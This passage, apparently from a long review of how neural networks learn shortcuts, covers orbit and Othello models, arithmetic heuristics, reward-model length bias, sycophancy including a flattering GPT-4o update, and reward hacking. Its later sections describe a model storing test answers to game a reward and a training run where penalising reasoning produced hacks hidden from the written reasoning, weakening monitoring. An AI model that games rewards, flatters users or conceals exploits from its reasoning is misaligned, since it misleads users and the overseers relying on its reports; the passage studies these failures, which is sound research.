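where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to work out which law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all meaningless. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. The oracle's predictions produced Newton's law all five times.

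The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer did not apply Newton's law. They don't show that it learned five other laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, however bad the predictions are.

The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the masses. A light planet hardly moves its star, so its orbit contains almost no information about its own mass, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions contain more information about the masses. The implied law was still wrong, because its force fell exponentially with distance. The missing masses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

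In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and ten known force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the missing values poorly. They had surely trained on many explanations of Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

### Boards with the same legal moves

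Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on the lattice and on Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained five kinds of network on 20 million games written as lists of moves. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

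The table shows the Othello results for two of the networks. The last column gives accuracy, in per cent, after fine-tuning to predict which colour has more discs on the board.

| Model | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6 |
| Mamba-2, not pretrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1 |
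| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0 |

On the probe, pretraining didn't help the transformer and even made it worse at telling boards apart. But pretraining raised its accuracy on the natural question by 20 percentage points, so the model must have learned a lot about the board. The results probably conflict because the probe labels boards at random and supplies only 100 examples, so a model can do well only if it treats different move orders that lead to the same board as equivalent. Low scores therefore show that the model didn't use the board as its basis for generalising from little data, but it could still have had information about the board.

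Vafa and colleagues then found that the models tended to generalise by grouping states with the same legal next moves. In the lattice, all three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, but the walker can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. They calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second. All five networks scored lower on the first kind in both games. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

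The training objective would lead us to expect this. The loss on the next token depends only on which moves are legal now, and a transformer can reread the whole game at every step, so it doesn't need to distinguish two boards until their legal moves differ. A recurrent network has to carry its position forward from one token to the next, which may be why the recurrent networks did better than the transformer on the lattice. Grouping boards by their legal moves never causes an illegal move, so it causes errors only when someone reuses the model for a task that depends on the rest of the board.

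### A different diagnosis

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits to how the coordinates were encoded and how much history the transformer could use.

A transformer represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but before training their embeddings are as unrelated as those of bins 1 and 7,000, so the transformer has to learn the order of the bins from the data. Liu and colleagues took the model that Vafa and colleagues had released and trained a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The probe reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. They argue that a model with such a poor map can't work out distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on distance.

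They studied the cause in a simpler task, predicting points on a wave. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error in the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins makes this error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divides it by only 2.2. To keep the error constant, the data must therefore grow faster than the number of bins. This explains why the embeddings were poor, but it is a weaker explanation of the missing law. The original transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have compensated for much of the error in the embeddings.

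The obvious remedy is to use the coordinates themselves instead of bins, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that built up when the transformer continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the transformer learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set.

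The forces still didn't appear clearly inside the transformer until Liu and colleagues also shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star, whose mass is *M*. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and time steps of 0.2, as in their data. If it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The star pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

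Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to search the transformer's activations for quantities from Kepler's and Newton's accounts. For Kepler's, they looked for the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. For Newton's, they looked for the strength and direction of the force.

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Prediction error |
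|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | About 0.998 | About 0.9 | Lower |
| 2 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.999 | Higher |

Predictions were better with longer contexts because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out the noise. At the noise level that worked best in the researchers' tests, estimating the planet's speed from two positions gives an error of about 0.7, compared with a true speed of 1 in the example above. A developer who cared only about prediction error would therefore choose the long context and get a model that fits ellipses. The researchers got a model that used forces by shortening the context, which removed information that would have improved its predictions.

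### How much the reply explains

All the orbits in both papers obeyed Newton's law, so a lack of Newtonian data can't explain why the first transformer failed to apply it. In the reply, models trained on the same data with the same loss developed different internal quantities when only the context changed. This is strong evidence that a model's design affects which of two adequate descriptions it learns.

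It is weaker evidence about the original failure, because the two groups measured different things. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier result as showing that forces did not appear in the transformer's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues had tested its behaviour after fine-tuning. A probe may be able to read a force that does not affect that behaviour. In the reply's data, every star has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input. Probing an untrained transformer of the same design would show how much of the 0.999 comes from training.

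In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show that an agent can predict poorly even when a probe can read its internal state or when it performs well. They studied agents that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, by predicting how an internal state will change. In one test, they gave the agent the exact current state but added noise to its predictions of the next one. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but the agent performed worse. Another agent, TD-MPC2, was trained on images and earned high rewards even though its internal predictions soon went wrong. When the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the predictions alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

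The most useful next experiment would combine the two orbit papers by fine-tuning the long-context and short-context transformers to predict forces, then running the symbolic regression again. If the regression recovered Newton's law only from the short-context transformer, that would show that what the probes found matters for new tasks. If it recovered the law from neither, the diagnosis of the original failure would be incomplete.

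### Is fitting an ellipse a shortcut?

Under Newton's law, a lone planet bound to a star follows an ellipse, so Kepler's rule isn't a coincidence in the data, like a photographer's signature on pictures of waterbirds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's discovery as a gain in understanding, because it let a compact geometric model reproduce the astronomers' tables. Liu and colleagues are harsher about the transformer with the long context. They call it a curve-fitter and compare what it does to memorising, although it predicted orbits that weren't in its training data.

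Whether the rule is a shortcut depends on where people will use it. It never fails for undisturbed planets. But suppose a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine. Two steps later, most of its last 100 positions still lie on the old ellipse, so a rule that fits one ellipse to all of them will predict the wrong path, while a rule that computes the force from the last two positions will already predict the right one. If the settings of interest include spacecraft, the shape of the earlier path is a shortcut cue. A model can't learn the difference from the training data, because no planet in the data ever changes its orbit.

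The short-context transformer also depends on a regularity in its training data. It can't determine the star's mass from two positions, so it must rely on the value that all the training stars share. Around a star twice as heavy, it would calculate only half the correct force. A third position would be enough to determine the mass, and a context of 100 contains far more information than that. A model can therefore have forces in its activations and still rely on shortcuts. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and trying both models on engine burns and heavier stars would test this directly.

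### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A model may also have a large collection of narrow rules instead of a single one like Kepler's or Newton's. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism language models use to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on one problem, replaced part of its activations with those from another problem, and measured how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

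Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an operand's size, to a remainder after division or to particular digits. Together, the neurons can produce an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose the correct answer is 158. If one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, a second does so for results from 140 to 165 and a third for results that end in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

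They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these, then tested the classification by switching off all the neurons of one type at a time. This lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally lowered it less on other problems. The model's mistakes also fit this account. The problems it got wrong had plenty of matching neurons, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less than on problems it got right. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training, the narrow rules were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage where the model was good at arithmetic, and no general algorithm later replaced them.

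The researchers defined the types, so their categories could make a more unified mechanism look fragmented. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a mechanism after studying addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these models represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. For example, to add 27 and 35 on the circle of 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which represents a last digit of 2. The circle of 100 and the overall size can supply the tens digit, giving 62.

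When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activations with ones calculated from this description, GPT-J's answers recovered almost as well as when they used the real activations. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they say this method may be one of several that a model uses together. The two accounts overlap, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing camps. For example, a neuron that fires when the sum ends in 2 implements a narrow rule in one account and detects a position on the circle of ten in the other. The accounts differ mainly on whether the neurons form a coordinated procedure.

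Later work partly supports the neuron-level account. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that Llama 3 models use a common core of these neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code, so the rules, however narrow, aren't tied to one way of writing a problem. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This confirms that the neurons largely determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence about why the other attempt failed, because the copied activations came from late layers that already contained the solution.

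A model can use many narrow rules without relying on shortcuts. For example, the last digits of two numbers always determine the last digit of their sum. But a collection of such rules isn't guaranteed to cover every case. Nikankin and colleagues studied only numbers that fit into a single token, up to about 1,000 in Llama 3, and warn that models that split numbers into digits may work differently.

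### Othello from the inside

Models trained on the game Othello appear to have both a proper representation of the board and a collection of narrow rules. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on random legal games and found that probes could read the board from its activations. When they edited those activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

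Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, strengthened this result by training transformers on two versions of the game at once. They could edit a model's representation of the board in one version using the directions in the activations that encoded the board in the other, almost as effectively as with the first version's own directions. When the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, a single rotation of the activations turned one game's representation into the other's. The board representation is therefore fairly abstract, which would be surprising if the model had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

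Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the model works out the board and the legal moves. They found neurons that each implement a local rule. One such rule is roughly to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its mistakes. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later found that short logical rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern hurt the model's predictions for that pattern several times more than for others, but the model usually still predicted the legal move, so it must have other ways to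 find that move.

These findings are compatible, because a model can use many local rules to compute a board. One reader of the post by Lin and colleagues objected that local checks may be an algorithm. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must do much of its work in parallel. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated checks if all its checks ran at once. On this view, the checks amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them.

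Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of a game and reaches about 7% near the end. How well a model learns the rules also depends on its training games. The paper describes a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which a model trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of this model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A model trained on random games didn't have these problems. Strong players reach only a small part of the game's possible positions, so the championship data contained many patterns of good play that a model could use instead of the rules.

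Even the model trained on random games seems to use one shortcut. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to the move number. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal later, so the move number helps to predict legal moves, although legality doesn't depend on it under the rules of Othello. Researchers could test this directly by collecting the unusual games in which a corner becomes legal early, and comparing the model's predictions with those for the same pattern of discs late in a game.

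## How do human ratings and automatic rewards teach shortcuts?

Othello-GPT and the orbit models learned only to predict data, but developers also train chatbots with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model answers a prompt, and OpenAI rates the answer using several reward signals, then updates the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

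A program can check a maths answer or run code against tests, but nobody can write one that checks whether advice is helpful. For tasks like giving advice, developers use a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Both kinds of reward measure something that usually accompanies a good answer, and a model trained on either may learn to produce that instead of a good answer.

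### From comparisons to a reward

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*). A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

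When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% probability that a person will prefer the first. If the first response scores one point higher, the probability is 73%. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss between these predictions and people's actual choices. The reward model is therefore a kind of classifier, and it can learn shortcuts as other classifiers do.

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons because longer answers usually contain more useful detail. A reward model that always scores the longer answer 0.85 points higher predicts this 70% exactly. Its loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing, even though it uses only the length of the answers.

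Developers then train the language model to maximise

$$R(x, y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from what it was at the start of this stage. A larger λ keeps the change smaller.

This second round of training makes a shortcut more harmful than it would be in an image classifier. A classifier can't change the images it is given, but a language model writes the answers that the reward model scores. If longer answers score higher, the language model can learn to pad its answers without adding anything useful. This padding breaks the correlation between length and quality that the reward model relies on, even before the language model is used in a new setting.

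### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of this training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with artificially generated preferences.

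| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before → after (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the third row, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers scored hardly better than the starting model's answers of the same length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing more. The figure for Stack may be higher because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit.

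For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer contains:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

On WebGPT, the target length *L* was 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer earned a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer earned 0.5. Models trained with this formula won about as often as models trained with the learned reward.

The language models that judged the wins may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the picked answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When it was trained without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive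 padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Aiming for length can therefore improve answers somewhat, so the experiment is better evidence that the learned rewards added little beyond length than that length was worthless.

The reward models seem to be the main source of the problem. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the reinforcement learning, including a larger λ and a penalty on length. Answers often became shorter, but they remained longer than the starting model's, and rewards fell. The comparisons used to train the reward models favoured longer answers only slightly, so the reward models had turned a weak cue into a strong one. A bias towards simple features would produce this result, since length is much easier to detect than quality.

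They also balanced the comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. Removing an informative cue usually lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data, as in the example of the shadow and the marker, but here accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation on WebGPT and kept accuracy at 62.5%, so at least some of the reliance on length was unnecessary.

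### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. It is harder to measure than length because agreement is often correct, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If users are usually right, agreement will correlate with accuracy in the comparisons, and a reward model can learn to use agreement as a cue for accuracy, which will fail when a user is wrong.

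Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted weights to the features:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

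Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature matters when the others are equal, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer would win a comparison. But no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. The comparisons therefore rewarded sycophancy to some extent, along with truthfulness.

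Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three replies to a user who believed each one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model preferred the persuasive reply to the bare correction 95% of the time, though some of that preference may be for detail, which the bare correction lacked. The explained correction is a fairer comparison. The reward model usually preferred it to the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false reply 45% of the time. These false replies were also unusually persuasive, because another reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The 45% therefore doesn't measure how often the reward model prefers falsehoods in ordinary use.

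The effect on trained models was mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, although selection with the same reward model produced less sycophantic answers when the conversation began with a request for the truth. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before this stage began, so the reward model can't have created all of it.

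### When is a preference for agreement a mistake?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how valid users' claims were and how much each answer agreed with them. They studied three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models' answers; and Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to capture different values. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

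| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was larger for valid claims, so most of the reward for agreeing was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model could still learn to favor agreement in general. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred agreement even more for invalid claims. A reward model that reproduced those votes perfectly would still reward sycophancy, so a better network wouldn't help. The comparison between valid and invalid claims is rough because they also differ in subject.

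Developers increasingly use language models as judges, with a written list of criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues screened 3,602 values and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, some on rubrics that emphasised these values and others on rubrics that suppressed them. Undeserved agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher in the copies trained on rubrics that emphasised the values. When values were picked at random, some increased undeserved agreement and others reduced it. A kindly worded rubric can therefore increase sycophancy, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

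Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenge the idea that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three openly documented model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table gives their average sycophancy scores in per cent.

| Test | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
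| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Adopts the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the increase in the last two rows happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate chosen answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data using a direction in each model's activations that tracks sycophancy. In every model family, the four datasets that activated this direction most came from supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues present this as suggestive evidence, since activating the direction doesn't prove that a dataset taught the behaviour.

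This is strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because these developers trained their models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Human preferences could also have entered earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, because developers often take the answers for that stage from existing models, which may have learned to please people. Developers could test this by removing sycophantic answers from the fine-tuning data, retraining, and then applying the same preference training. If sycophancy stayed low, the fine-tuning data would be the main cause, but if it returned, the preferences would be enough to produce it.

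OLMo 3's score for adopting the user's opinion rose from 82% to 94% in its last training stage, which follows preference training and rewards answers that a program can check. This was one of the largest increases late in training. The reason for it is unclear, because the programs don't reward agreement.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

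The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are informative, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

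OpenAI's tests before the release failed because they had a weakness similar to that of an in-distribution test. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers looked good.

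OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the new reward. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect across 14 other models, where placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. Some sycophancy in a deployed chatbot may therefore come from the information it receives about the user rather than from its rewards.

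### Three failures that look alike

A model may behave badly after reinforcement learning for several reasons, which can look the same from outside but need different remedies. The reward may have been for the wrong thing, which is called objective misspecification. The reward may have been right, but the model learned a different goal that earned just as much reward. Or the model may recognise a loophole in the reward and exploit it.

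The CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin, even though its reward was correct. The two behaviors earn different rewards only on levels where the coin is not at the far right, and the agent never played such levels in training.

If this diagnosis is correct, changing the levels should fix the problem without any change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which agents were trained with a randomly placed coin in different proportions of their levels. Agents that trained on more of these levels later ignored the coin less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the basic experiment, then trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in only the last fifth of each level. That agent could find coins in any part of a level. This small variation was enough because going to the far end no longer always earned the reward.

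For an example of a faulty reward, suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, and rewards the model if the program sorts three particular lists correctly. The model writes a program that stores the three answers and returns them. This program earns the full reward, so training on more tasks of the same kind would not discourage storing answers. The developer has to change the reward, for instance by testing the program on new lists each time.

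Researchers call this reward hacking. The sorting program alone doesn't show what the model has learned. The model may have learned a habit of storing answers because this often earned a reward. Or it may detect that the tests don't check everything the developer wants, and choose whichever behaviour earns more reward. In the second case, no cue is misleading the model, so its behaviour isn't a shortcut in the sense used for CoinRun. Its errors come from its goal, and it could probably have written a proper sorting program.

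Next, researchers could tell the model that hidden tests will use new lists. A model with a fixed habit should keep storing answers, while one that deliberately exploits loopholes should write a real sorting program. But a model with a weak habit might also change its behaviour because the prompt has changed. Researchers would get better evidence by varying only whether the loophole works, in ways the model can discover for itself, and checking whether the model uses the loophole only when it works.

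| Failure | Reward during training | Experiment that would support the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is for the wrong thing | Higher for the bad behaviour, or no lower | Correct the reward and retrain on the same tasks |
| Two goals earn the same reward | The same for both goals | Keep the reward and vary the training tasks |
| The model recognises a loophole | Higher for the loophole, or no lower | Keep the trained model and open or close the loophole |

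The first and last diagnoses can both be true of the same model, because a model can recognise a loophole only if the developer's reward is faulty. The length experiments establish that the reward was faulty, but not that the model recognised the loophole. Singhal and colleagues showed that their reward models scored longer responses higher, but a language model can learn to write more without representing that nobody wanted padding.

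### What a model writes before it acts

If a model writes in its reasoning that the tests cover only three lists, so it will store the answers, it has evidently identified the loophole. Such statements are useful evidence because an observer could rarely infer them from the final program.

A model's written reasoning is less useful if training has affected it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write there. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

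According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. Among cases where the model hacked, the share with no sign of the hack in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

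If the number of hacks grew in line with those features of the solutions, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that the penalty was working.

The mechanism is the same as with length. At the start of training, mentions of hacking were a good indicator of hacking, so penalizing them seemed like a way to penalize the hacking itself. The model could avoid the penalty by continuing to hack without mentioning it, which broke the link between the two. In a comparable Google run, the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The evidence comes from just one small run and one comparison, so the effect sizes could be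 quite different in another model.

Hacks that the written reasoning doesn't mention also don't show that the model had learned to deceive. It may have recognised each loophole and left it out of its reasoning, or it may have used loopholes out of habit, with no plan to leave out. Penalising stated plans would favour both. An explicit plan to exploit a loophole is good evidence that the model recognised it, but the absence of a plan is weak evidence that it did not, especially after training has penalised such plans.

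This evidence may also become weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Base models that predict text better tend to reason better without writing anything down, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI's own pre-release tests of models also found that several properties that make monitoring possible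 are weakening.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

Developers can't always repair a faulty reward, because checking answers properly may be too expensive or difficult. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues propose a method that leaves the reward unchanged. They explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then omit the request when the model is used. The model then behaves better than it would have after ordinary training.

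In the sorting example, the training prompt would tell the model to write a program that works only on the three listed tests. The model might still store the answers and earn the full reward. But it would be following an instruction, so training would be less likely to teach it to store answers when nobody asks for that. The method pairs the bad behaviour with a cue throughout training, then removes the cue. Developers usually try to stop a model from relying on such a cue, but here they want it to.

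The method may also limit how far bad behaviour spreads. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic describes parallel work by Tan and colleagues, who named the method and found that it can prevent this spread. The method can also help a model learn only one of two traits that appear together in the training data. Azarbal and colleagues used it during reinforcement learning and found that it can reduce reward hacking.

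These results suggest that what a model learns from a rewarded action depends partly on how the prompt frames that action. Changing the prompt doesn't correct the reward, though, and a model that has learned to store answers on request can still do so. Prompts that draw out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tend to work better, but Anthropic found this relationship noisy, so developers may have trouble choosing a good prompt in advance. In some cases, repeating the training data more times weakened the prompt's effect.

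## What else could explain the same failures?

A drop in accuracy on an unusual test can have several causes besides a shortcut. Questions from the standard test may have leaked into the training data (contamination), so that the model memorised the answers. The model may have seen too few relevant examples, or it may lack the capacity or computation for the problem. The input encoding may hide something the task requires, as Liu and colleagues argued about planetary orbits. The prompt may fail to draw out an ability the model has, or the model may never have received the information it needs. The test itself may be faulty.

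These explanations predict different results when researchers reverse the suspected cue, retrain on data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer, use a larger model or more computation, or ask the same question in another form.

| Explanation | Cue reversed | Training data balanced | Capacity grows | Question put differently |
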